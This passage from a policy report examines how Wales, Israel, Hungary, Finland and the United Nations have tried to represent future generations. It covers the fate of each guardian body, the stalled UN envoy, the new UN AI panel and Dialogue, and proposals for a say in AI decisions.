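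Other guardian bodies have the same gap. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, compared institutions in six countries, including Wales, and found that only one had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. A small office has reason to focus on decisions its own government can make. In *A Warning from the Future* (2026), Walker told the new Senedd that it also represents the 328,000 children who will be born in Wales by 2050. But the people who would lose most from human extinction would mostly have been born after 2050 and outside Wales.

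### The M4 relief road

The Act's most famous success is the cancellation of the M4 relief road, a planned 14-mile, six-lane motorway south of Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, made the decision in June 2019, although the government had already spent over £100 million on the road. Its expected cost had risen above £1.6 billion, and he ruled that it would do irreversible damage to wildlife. Emily Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, quotes Walker's view that the Act helped to protect habitats and spare future generations huge costs.

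The road is a better test of the office than the data centres, because the interests of many living people conflicted with those of future generations. Drivers stuck in traffic outside Newport wanted relief soon, but the road would have permanently destroyed wetlands. Howe, then the commissioner, opposed it publicly and at the inquiry.

It is hard to show that the commissioner or the Act changed the result. The inspector who ran the inquiry worked under the same Act and concluded that the road was in the public interest and the environmental objections were overstated. Drakeford's predecessor as first minister, Carwyn Jones, had favoured the road while both the Act and the commissioner were in place. The road's prospects changed after Drakeford took over, which suggests that his own judgement mattered more than the Act or the commissioner. Cost is another explanation, though he said he would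 have refused the road on environmental grounds even if the money had been available.

The Act may have had a weaker effect, by giving a politician who already doubted the road a respectable legal reason to refuse it. It may also have helped the decision last. Labour and Plaid Cymru voted down a Conservative attempt to revive the road in June 2025, and the Plaid government ruled it out again a year later.

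If Howe's opposition raised the chance of cancelling the £1.6 billion road by one percentage point, the expected saving was £16 million, roughly ten years' funding for her office. But cancelling the road also lost any benefits it would have brought. If the inspector was right that these outweighed the harm the road would do, raising the chance of cancellation did damage. Whether the office was worth its funding therefore depends much more on the quality of its advice than on its cost.

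### Can anyone enforce the duty?

The courts have done little to enforce the Act. Campaigners relied on it to try to stop the closure of Cymer Afan Comprehensive, a school near Port Talbot that shut in 2019. A High Court judge refused to let the challenge proceed. She held that the Act sets a general, aspirational target and that judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, is not the right way to enforce it. A refusal at this early stage carries less weight than a full judgment, so somebody could try again, but councils have little reason to fear such a challenge. The duty to publish a response to a formal recommendation is much more specific, and a court would probably find it easier to enforce.

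People can still cite the Act when challenging official decisions. Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, relied on it in a successful appeal against a short-term licence, according to Stephen Price in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*. The Act had some force without a court order because officials required to consider the long term could hardly defend a licence too short for the business to plan ahead.

The other check is the auditor general, who examines whether public bodies set and pursue their objectives as the Act requires. In a study published on the same day as the commissioner's 2025 report, the auditors found that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", the BBC reported in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. They found good examples, but also public bodies that had given the Act "little or no explicit consideration", and they singled out the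 health system. In 2021, the Senedd's Public Accounts Committee had also found progress too slow. It partly blamed short-term funding from the Welsh Government, which makes it hard for a council or health board to plan for the next decade.

In his own report, Walker asked the next government to review the Act. He told the Senedd's equality and social justice committee that the report was partly meant to influence the parties' manifestos before the 2026 election. He later welcomed the new government's commitments on food strategy, renewable energy and nature recovery, which he said reflected some of his recommendations. Plaid Cymru might have made them anyway, since they are popular with its voters.

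### The argument over the office

The bluntest criticism of the office is in anonymous comments under Nation.Cymru's reports, which do not show how many people agree. One reader calls it expensive and says that it "has zero impact". Another blames it for stopping the relief road, which he thinks set the economy back 20 years, and for now obstructing AI. The complaints are hard to reconcile, since an office with no impact could not have done that much damage. The auditors' findings and the history of the road fit the first complaint better.

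If Wales pauses, developers may go elsewhere and take the jobs with them. A commenter points out that the UK government estimates a need for at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all the country's data centres today. But many developers are already waiting for electricity. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes power as the binding constraint, and says Microsoft withdrew from a planned £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the 2030s. A pause of a few months would do little harm to such a project. But Walker tied his pause to the publication of guidance, which only ministers control, so it has no fixed end date and could do much more harm.

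A pause has one clear advantage for people born later. If ministers turn a developer away this year, it can apply again next year under better rules, but a finished data centre may use land, water and power for decades.

Critics also object that nobody elected the commissioner. One reader calls Walker an "inside appointee" of the previous Labour government and wants an elected minister to take over the job, with real legal powers. Defenders can reply that the commissioner's lack of power makes the appointment acceptable, since elected ministers can refuse everything he asks for. He has also shown some independence by criticizing the next government. An elected minister would have more power but would face the pressure to please today's voters that the office exists to counter.

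Future people also cannot correct a proxy who gets their interests wrong. The commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary 10-year-old in the Wales of 2050, who thanks the people of today for clean air and for making difficult decisions. One of the commenters, who wants his grandchildren to be skilled workers at the forefront of AI, could write an equally convincing foreword in which a child thanks Wales for building data centres. Walker at least has to publish his evidence and consult businesses, unions and public bodies before he writes his main report, so others can check his reasoning.

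His defenders credit the Act and the office with a new school curriculum, greener transport policies, action on all kinds of river pollution, not only in protected rivers, and the United Nations' proposal for an envoy for future generations. As with the road, it is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. According to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*, Walker wants the Senedd to add a Committee for the Future, based partly on Finland's. Its members would be elected politicians who, unlike him, could vote on the laws they criticized.

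## Israel, Hungary and Finland: which bodies for future people lasted

Finland's Committee for the Future, which Walker wants the Senedd to copy, dates from 1993 and still exists, though it can only advise. Israel and Hungary each created a guardian body with much stronger powers. Israel's could delay a bill and Hungary's could go to court, but neither body kept its powers for more than about five years.

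### Israel's power of delay

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. Yosef Lapid, the leader of a small liberal party, proposed it. His first draft would have required ministers to consult the commissioner before issuing relevant regulations, according to *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations* (Kopča, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that draws on an interview with the former deputy commissioner. The final law mostly confined the commissioner to parliament's own work. It covered technology but not defence or foreign affairs, so military AI would have fallen outside the commissioner's remit.

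Under the law, translated into English in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), when the commissioner declared a bill relevant to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debates and allow him reasonable time, at his discretion, to collect data and write an opinion. He had no veto, but he could delay a bill, and a budget measure that had to pass by the end of December would lose most of its value if delayed until January. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), a short profile, describes delay as perhaps the commission's most significant power. The commissioner could also demand documents from ministries and state companies, though a minister could refuse on grounds of security, foreign relations or public safety.

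Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, became commissioner with up to four staff and about €400,000 a year. *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that he sped up the passage of a law bringing disabled children into ordinary schools by informally threatening government representatives with his power of delay. The law helped children who were already alive, although Shoham had defined future generations as people not yet born. He had agreed to speak for today's children too, which reduced the apparent conflict between present and future interests.

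Shoham's office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. Kopča reports that an average Knesset member submitted about ten bills in the same period, of which two or three passed. The comparison is rough, because Shoham may have picked causes that already had support. His successes included a clean air law, which also benefited living people.

Shoham avoided using delay aggressively because a simple majority could change the law that created his office. The Speaker still appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. Legislators complained about the cost and, in words that Jones and colleagues quote, felt that the commission "received too much authority to interfere in their work". Kopča dates the formal abolition to 2007, while Rose and Hoffmann date it to 2010.

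The commission cost each Israeli about six euro cents a year, so cost seems unlikely to have been the main reason. The writer of the fourth bill to abolish it argued more convincingly that every law should take care of future generations, so taxpayers did not need to fund a separate body. But the original law's explanatory notes had already given a reason to doubt this: politicians sometimes solve their voters' current problems and leave the consequences to "another government or another Knesset".

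### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament voted almost unanimously for an ombudsman for future generations at the end of 2007, after two earlier attempts had failed. To win enough votes, supporters had narrowed the job from justice between generations to the environment. Within that field, the ombudsman had greater powers than its Israeli counterpart.

Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office in May 2008 with 35 staff and just under €1 million a year. Anyone could send him an environmental complaint. He could investigate it, demand confidential information from businesses and, if irreversible damage was imminent, enter the site. He could also suspend a harmful administrative decision until a legal review, or ask the Constitutional Court to examine a law. In his first 18 months, his office handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations.

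Early on, Fülöp's office stopped a change to the plan for Budapest's 15th district that would have allowed more building on open ground and increased pollution. The office acknowledged that protecting living people from pollution largely overlaps with protecting their descendants. This overlap gave Fülöp allies among the living, but each case also gave him an opponent, such as a developer, a factory owner or an official whose decision he challenged. Ministries sometimes failed to send him draft laws in time, and he came into conflict with a wealthy supporter of the government that Viktor Orbán formed in 2010.

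Orbán's coalition used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution. In 2012, the ombudsman became a deputy to a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Fülöp resigned that September.

The deputy has much the same responsibilities on paper as Fülöp had, but in practice needs the commissioner's agreement to exercise them and depends on the commissioner for staff and money. In *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (2024), Rose scored such bodies on 21 features of their formal powers and legal status. The Hungarian office's score fell from 19 to 13, and the deputy has no independent right to go to court. In August 2026, Rose and Hoffmann still described the post as one of two deputy positions.

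Fülöp's powers may not have been the main reason for the reform, which merged four commissioners with different subjects into one office and so did not single out future people. A government that wanted fewer independent critics of any kind would have done the same.

### Finland's committee of politicians

In 1992 the Finnish parliament told the government to report on the country's long-term future, and the next year it set up a temporary committee to reply. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are legislators from all the parties, in proportion to their seats. The committee answers each government report on the future, chooses its other subjects itself and makes recommendations to other committees. It has no power to delay a bill or act on a citizen's complaint.

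Since 1998 Finland's Committee for the Future has also assessed technology for the parliament, including AI. In 2018 it published a study of 100 radical technologies that could change Finnish society by 2037, with AI prominent among them. In 2021 its members questioned GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, at a committee hearing. This work can teach legislators about AI, but ministries and other committees draft and amend AI bills.

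The Finnish committee's effect on laws and budgets is hard to trace. Jones and colleagues credit it with influencing the parliament's agenda and say governments have tended to adopt its responses to their reports, but name no law or budget that it changed. A minister who takes a committee's advice seldom records where the idea came from, and might have had the same idea anyway. Takle studied Germany and Norway in *National political institutions for future generations* and concluded that such institutions mainly remind politicians of the future consequences of their decisions.

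The committee also seems to have annoyed few people. Its members are legislators and it cannot delay bills, so other legislators have less reason to resent its advice. Abolishing it would also take committee seats from every party.

### Do strong bodies fall more often?

The three histories suggest that legislators cut back bodies that can obstruct them and tolerate the rest. Rose's comparison of eight independent guardians allows a slightly better test of this. He called a guardian strong if an act of parliament created it and it had at least one power that politicians could not ignore, such as a right to delay a decision or to receive an answer.

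| | Dismantled | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commissioner | Wales's commissioner |
| **Weak** | Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations | Hungary's deputy commissioner, Canada's environment commissioner, Malta's Guardian of Future Generations |

Two of the three strong bodies fell, compared with two of the five weak ones. If four of the eight had fallen at random, there would have been a 50% chance that at least two of them were strong. The result also depends on counting Hungary twice. If the ombudsman and the deputy are one body that survived in a weaker form, only one of three strong bodies fell, compared with two of four weak ones.

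The counts alone therefore show almost nothing. The reported motives are better evidence, at least for Israel, where legislators openly objected to the commission's authority.

The British and French bodies had little power, but neither lasted. Britain's commission had 60 staff but no act of parliament establishing it, and it often criticized government policy. In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the commission, citing the need to save money. France's council could do little more than give advice. Its president resigned in protest when the government decided to test nuclear weapons, and nobody replaced him.

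Malta's guardian has survived with a budget of €70,000 a year. Members resigned in its early years because it had so little money, and the government then increased its budget. But Rose and Hoffmann found that the ministry's annual reports often list no activities for the guardian, and they consider it largely symbolic.

Rose concludes that guardians of medium strength last best, if they have a firm legal basis and depend partly on politicians, who also depend on them. This fits his cases, but only a few bodies have medium strength. He also found that all four dismantled guardians ended close to a change of government, and this timing may matter as much as their powers. A new government has made no promises to its predecessor's guardian and is often looking for savings.

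Rose left Finland's committee out of the eight bodies because its members are politicians rather than independent experts. Unlike the Israeli and Hungarian bodies, the Finnish committee has no obstructive powers and is made up of legislators. Either difference could explain why it lasted. Finding out which one mattered would require studying a committee of legislators that could delay bills.

### Why a majority creates a guardian and then turns against it

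The present majority creates a guardian, pays for it and can abolish it. The philosopher Michael Kates, whose argument Rose tests, thought that strong guardians would therefore never exist, since politicians who care too little about the future have no reason to create a body that would force them to care more. Rose found the opposite in Israel and Hungary, which created the two strongest guardians when growth was below average and unemployment was above average.

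Creating a guardian for future generations is politically easy. Legislators do not yet know whose bills it will hold up, so each sees only a small risk to her own plans, and she can tell voters that she has done something for their grandchildren. Once the guardian starts work, it holds up a particular minister's bill, which gives that minister a strong reason to act against it. The future people who benefit from the guardian cannot defend it, and most of the living people who benefit will leave that to others.

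Jones and colleagues call this a major dilemma, because politicians are unlikely to accept a body strong enough to protect future people. They recommend starting with a weak body, because they think a small step is better than none.

A guardian can, however, survive without achieving much. Suppose a parliament has a 2 percent chance each year of abolishing a guardian that obstructs nothing. In the table's middle column, each bill obstructed in a year adds 1 percentage point to that chance. In the last column, resentment builds up faster, and the bills together add 0.1 percentage points times the square of their number. The average lifetime is one divided by the yearly chance, so a guardian with a 7 percent chance of abolition lasts about 14 years on average.

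| Bills obstructed each year | Lifetime total if each adds 1 point | Lifetime total if resentment builds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 48 |
| 5 | 71 | 111 |
| 10 | 83 | 83 |
| 20 | 91 | 48 |

If every obstruction adds the same risk, the most aggressive guardian achieves the most, even though it lasts less than five years. If resentment builds up, a guardian achieves the most by obstructing four or five bills a year, and Shoham's restraint makes sense. Both columns treat all bills as equally important, so they understate the value of survival if the most important bill comes late. Israel's commission, for example, could not comment on an AI bill in 2026, however much it achieved before 2006.

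### Protections against abolition

Constitutional status makes a guardian harder to abolish, but that protection failed in Hungary. The ombudsman's work rested partly on a constitutional right to a healthy environment, and removing him required a two-thirds vote in parliament. Orbán's coalition had won two-thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote. Jones and colleagues point out that Britain's parliament can repeal any law, so even this protection is unavailable there.

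Some scholars would entrench guardians by referendum, so that a parliamentary majority alone could not remove them. The democratic objection is that this binds the people it should help. Someone born in 2040 who thinks the guardian misunderstands her interests would have to win a referendum to abolish it. A constitution could meet part of this objection by requiring a new vote every 20 or 30 years, but each vote would also give the guardian's opponents a chance to abolish it.

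A fixed term protects a commissioner from dismissal but doesn't ensure that anyone will fill the post afterwards. Israel's commissioner served for five years, and the Speaker could remove him only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction. But no one had to remove him, because the Speaker could wait for his term to end. France's council also ended with an empty post. A law could prevent such vacancies by keeping the old commissioner in office until a successor arrives, or by letting a court make the appointment after a deadline. But voters might then be unable to get rid of an unpopular commissioner, since a minority that liked her could block every replacement.

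A guardian's funding is harder to protect. The Israeli law gave the commissioner a separate line in the Knesset's budget, which made cuts visible, but the Knesset still set the amount. The Hungarian ombudsman also had a separate budget, and the 2011 reform brought large cuts. A permanent endowment would be safer, since the guardian could operate on the income without asking parliament for money each year. But it would reduce an elected parliament's control over public spending, which is one of its most important powers, and legislators would have to explain to voters why they had guaranteed income to a guardian but not to a hospital.

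Public support may also help, and it raises less of a democratic objection. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Survey on Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (2024), which covered six countries including the United States, India and Nigeria, lists the power to sue governments among the popular choices. But the Knesset abolished Israel's commission even though support for it had grown after it began work.

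Finland's committee is protected because politicians in every party have a share in it. It also largely answers the democratic objection, because voters elect all 17 members. But the members need support from their parties and today's voters to keep their seats. If a future AI bill pleased voters but put later generations at risk, the members would have much the same reasons to support it as the rest of parliament.

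## The United Nations: a declaration on future generations and an envoy on hold

A guardian body in Cardiff or Helsinki has little influence over AI systems built abroad, and few countries build the leading ones. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Anyone who wants to speak for future people everywhere would therefore look to the United Nations, which has 193 member states.

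On 22 September 2024 those states adopted the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 promised actions with two annexes. One annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, mentions a proposal for a UN envoy to speak for people not yet born. In the other, the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. The UN has since created both, but by August 2026 it had not appointed the envoy. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo noted in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* that nobody had yet tried to reconcile the two annexes.

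### What the Declaration commits states to do

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which leaves out today's children. On technology, states pledge to "harness the benefits of existing, new and emerging technologies and mitigate the associated risks". The rest of that pledge is about digital divides, training and the transfer of technology to poorer countries. The Declaration doesn't mention AI or human extinction by name.

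An earlier draft of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* called for "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy technology". The final version calls for "responsible and ethical use" instead, which emphasizes how people use technology more than whether the technology itself is safe. The change probably did little harm to future people, because the Assembly's later resolution on AI lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems among the subjects for discussion.

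The UN General Assembly cannot make law for its members, but it controls its own calendar, staff and budget. So the effect of each promise in the Declaration depends on the verb it uses and on who has to act.

| Verb | What states said they would do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Pledge to" | Mitigate the risks of new technologies | A political promise that no court can enforce |
| "Take note of" | The secretary-general's proposal for an envoy | None |
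| "Decide to" | Hold a high-level review meeting in the session that opens in September 2028 | The Assembly has to hold the meeting unless it changes its mind |
| "Request" | A report from the secretary-general for that meeting | UN staff have to write it |

"Take note" is the weakest of the four. In 2001 the Assembly clarified that the phrase means neither approval nor disapproval. The wording was probably deliberate, since governments had contested every sentence of the Declaration for months, according to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024).

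### Five years of waiting for an envoy

Adam Day of United Nations University pointed out that the idea of an envoy goes back at least to the Brundtland report of 1987. Campaigners took it up around the 2012 Earth Summit. On 21 September 2021, the secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Assembly, "I will appoint a Special Envoy for Future Generations" (Hashmi, 2021, *UN Chief Says Will Appoint Special Envoy For Future Generations*).

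According to The Ecologist's *Envoy for future generations* (2024), the proposed UN envoy would advocate for future generations, raise awareness of how decisions affect them, help others work together and report to the Assembly every year. These duties include no power to delay or veto decisions. The Welsh commissioner, one of the models for the post, can require a public body to publish its answer to a formal recommendation.

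Day wrote that many observers, himself included, thought the proposal had been dropped during the negotiations over the Declaration. But on 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, the UN's policy chief, Guy Ryder, announced in Hamburg that Guterres would go ahead with the appointment. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), a progress check by a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, says the appointment was to come "in the coming weeks".

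In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. UN officials still finished the post's terms of reference and a budget proposal by July, and the UN tracker of the Declaration's progress marks that step as completed. The same entry lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and continuing reforms. The proposed budget for 2026 left the envoy out.

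The reforms, known as UN80, are a programme of cuts and reorganization that Guterres launched in 2025. According to United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, he has largely finished his part, and the decisions are now up to member states. The Assembly set up a working group, led by Jamaica and New Zealand, on how the UN creates and reviews all its tasks, of which the envoy was at most one example. The group reported by the end of March 2026, and on 31 March the Assembly adopted a resolution based on its work. Tilbury found in August that this had not ended the hold on the appointment.

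Secretary-General Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The states only took note of his proposal, so his successor can drop it without breaking any promise they made.

Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a group of governments that want it carried out. Guterres's office is setting up a network of staff across UN agencies who are supposed to bring long-term thinking into ordinary work. According to the United Nations tracker, the network's first meeting was planned for early 2026, but Tilbury was still calling the network "incoming" in August.

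In July 2026 governments reaffirmed the plan for the 2028 review. A February copy of the United Nations tracker listed the first step towards the secretary-general's report, collecting material from UN agencies, as "not started". That is not worrying with more than two years to go. But if the envoy's post is still empty by then, the meeting will review a Declaration whose best-known proposal was never carried out.

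The European Union has moved faster than the UN. In March 2026 the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations. The commissioner in charge already had the subject in his portfolio, so the Commission didn't need to create a new post. But much of the strategy is about people alive today, including young people's jobs and housing. It also makes a "Youth Check" part of ordinary lawmaking, to screen proposals for their effect on young people, who are not future generations as the Declaration defines them.

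### The two AI bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how they work. The secretary-general holds an open competition for the panel and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

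Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The panel mainly produces a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can explain how an AI system might escape its developers' control but cannot tell governments to license the developers. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year and ends with a summary by its two chairs.

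The panel and the Dialogue must also stay out of military matters, a limit that negotiators tightened during drafting. The June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. By July, the draft applied them to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the final resolution kept that change. Autonomous weapons are therefore still left to the talks in Geneva, which work by consensus.

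More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places on the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the bargaining over the panel's independence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, and richer countries refused. Nearly everyone wanted to protect it from big technology companies, but four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

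The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports, and governments approve its summaries. The AI panel reports every year, and the resolution doesn't give governments a right to approve the text. This makes it harder for a government to remove a finding about a distant danger, but it may also make the report easier to ignore, because no government has endorsed it.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with a fuller one due in 2027. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The report found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. According to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*, it also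 found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel's warning about catastrophe is useful to future generations even if the panel did not have them in mind.

Most of the world's governments attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where they discussed the report. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The chairs' summary gives more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

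They did not agree on much. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights. The legal scholars thought that wider access to AI was the theme most likely to produce real commitments. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. The new chairs are supposed to find "common understandings" on priorities at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

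### How the United States and China treated them

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. The same morning, it requested a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But it objected when Guterres named the panel's members. According to a report carried by Inquirer Plus, its representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection was not transparent.

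China has presented itself as a champion of international cooperation on AI and backed the UN process through the Group of 77. But it has also promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish when they signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which focuses mainly on chip and mineral supplies and had 24 members by the summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives both figures and reports that some experts doubted either group had much to offer yet.

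Whoever starts a group can choose whom to invite, which may be part of the attraction for both powers. Other governments can still take part in more than one forum. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June, and a few days later its ambassador was co-chairing the UN Dialogue.

### Every state, every living person and future people

Guterres said that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). That is true, and new for AI, but representing every country is not the same as representing everyone alive, and even that would not give future people a voice.

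Every member state has one seat in the General Assembly, whatever its population, so people are represented very unequally. China and India together have about 35 percent of the world's population and 1 percent of the seats. The 97 least populous members, with less than 5 percent of the world's people, could win a majority vote. Governments also hold the seats, and they may not want what their citizens want.

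The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in the consultations before the Dialogue. Governments were the only group that gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. This suggests that hearing from every government is not enough to learn the public's priorities, though it doesn't prove that the public ranks safety first, because the people who write to the UN are not a cross-section of humanity.

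Even if the UN could represent every living person perfectly, some of its decisions would still go against the interests of future people. In the earlier example of delaying a powerful AI, a fair assembly of living people could reject a delay that would be worthwhile if future people were counted.

| Body | Every state | Every living person | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Yes, one seat per government | Partly, through governments and the organizations that attend | No |
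| Scientific panel | No, though members come from every region | No | No, though it studies risks that would affect them |
| Special envoy | No | No | Yes, if somebody held the post |

The resolution that created the two AI bodies does not mention future generations. The closest topic in the chairs' summary of the Dialogue is the protection of children, which the Center on International Cooperation highlights as a recurring theme. As in the American fight over pre-emption, rules written for children may also help people born later.

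AI companies, by contrast, got a new place in the UN system in the same month. On 2 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Its 44 or so members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission met within a week and chose the 2.2 billion people who are still offline as its priority. The companies have equipment and money that those people need, which is a good reason to invite them, but future people have nothing to offer the commission.

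### Why states resisted the envoy

Governments have said little in public about why they left the post empty, so their motives are partly guesswork. The reason on record is money, as the UN was planning to cut more than 2,500 jobs when funding for the envoy came up. It is hard to create a senior post while dismissing the people who run existing programmes.

The sum was probably small. If the envoy cost as much as the Welsh commissioner, about $2 million a year, that would be roughly 0.06 percent of the UN's regular budget. Yet two months after its budget committee turned down the envoy, the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue on AI, told the secretary-general to support them "within existing resources" and invited donations from governments, foundations and companies.

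Donors might have paid for the envoy too. The School of International Futures, which campaigns for the post, says on its website that philanthropic money is available. In September 2025 more than 70 organizations and 150 individuals signed an open letter asking for an envoy to be appointed that year. Private money would have answered the budget objection but raised another, because a donor with views about AI would be paying the person who speaks for future generations. Publishing the donations, as the Assembly requires for the AI bodies, would reduce but not remove that problem.

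Concern for sovereignty was probably a stronger reason. Governments that dislike oversight resist giving an envoy real authority, according to the World Federalist Movement – Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations*. This is a campaigner's account of its opponents, but events at the summit are consistent with it. Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact saying that the UN must not intervene in states' domestic affairs. The summit adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus without the amendment, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024). The Declaration also protects sovereignty by offering UN help to states only "upon their request".

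A democratic government can also object that the envoy would be unelected, a complaint critics make about the Welsh commissioner. Limiting the envoy to giving advice would largely answer this objection, but supporters fear that an envoy without power would be merely symbolic. Changes that reassure governments would therefore disappoint campaigners.

Many developing countries also have more urgent needs. A government whose schools lack electricity may reasonably ask why the UN should pay for an advocate for people in 2150, and add that future people need those schools too. The UN projects that about 40 percent of the babies born in 2050 will be African, so a minister who asks for computers and training for African countries is also asking on behalf of a large share of the next generations. This argument works for poverty and education but is much weaker for the risk of a catastrophe, which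 better access to AI would not reduce and might increase. Not all developing countries see the envoy as a distraction, since Namibia supported the idea and Jamaica helped lead the negotiations.

Another, simpler explanation for why the envoy and the panel fared differently is that the panel gives almost every government an assessment of AI that it can use now and couldn't produce itself, while the envoy would mostly criticize governments. No member had enough to gain from the post to fight for it at a time of cuts.

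The order of the coming reviews makes the delay matter more. In the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly can decide whether the AI panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. It will not review the Declaration until the following session, so an envoy appointed as a result would start work after the decision on the AI bodies.

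## Proposals for giving future people a say in decisions on AI

The UN envoy, if appointed, would be able to speak for future people but not to vote or delay decisions. Other proposals go further by changing what a parliament must read, who sits in it, who elects it or how easily a minority can slow it down. Their inventors were mostly thinking about the environment, so it is worth considering how they would work for a decision on AI.

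Suppose a parliament of 200 members is debating a bill that would make companies get a licence before training the most powerful AI models. A regulator could refuse if it thought a model might cause a catastrophe. After lobbying by AI companies, the government has added a clause that grants the licence automatically if the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days. The clause has 104 supporters and 96 opponents. Assume for now, though the companies would dispute it, that the clause is bad for future people because nobody can test such a model properly in 30 days.

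### Research bodies and impact statements

The mildest proposals only give legislators better information. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill propose that governments set up research bodies to report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Such a body could tell parliament how long it takes to test a powerful model, ideally before anyone drafts a bill. It could not remove a clause from the bill, although the law might require legislators to read its reports and respond.

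The United States had something similar in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995, when Congress closed it. According to a 1990 study that John and MacAskill cite, 91 percent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. According to another analysis they cite, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion, but this is harder to verify because Congress might have cut that spending anyway.

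John and MacAskill suggest that professional associations could choose the body's researchers, so that politicians can't pick friendly ones. For AI, this might let companies capture the body instead, since many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. Parliament could bar recent employees of those companies, but the body would then lose some of the best-informed candidates.

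A posterity impact statement would require a bill's sponsors to assess its effects on future generations. The proposal extends the environmental impact statements that many governments already require, and would cover any bill with significant effects beyond the usual horizon of two to four years. A British bill introduced by Lord Bird would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead. John and MacAskill want the statements to have no cut-off date and to avoid discounting harm merely because it comes later.

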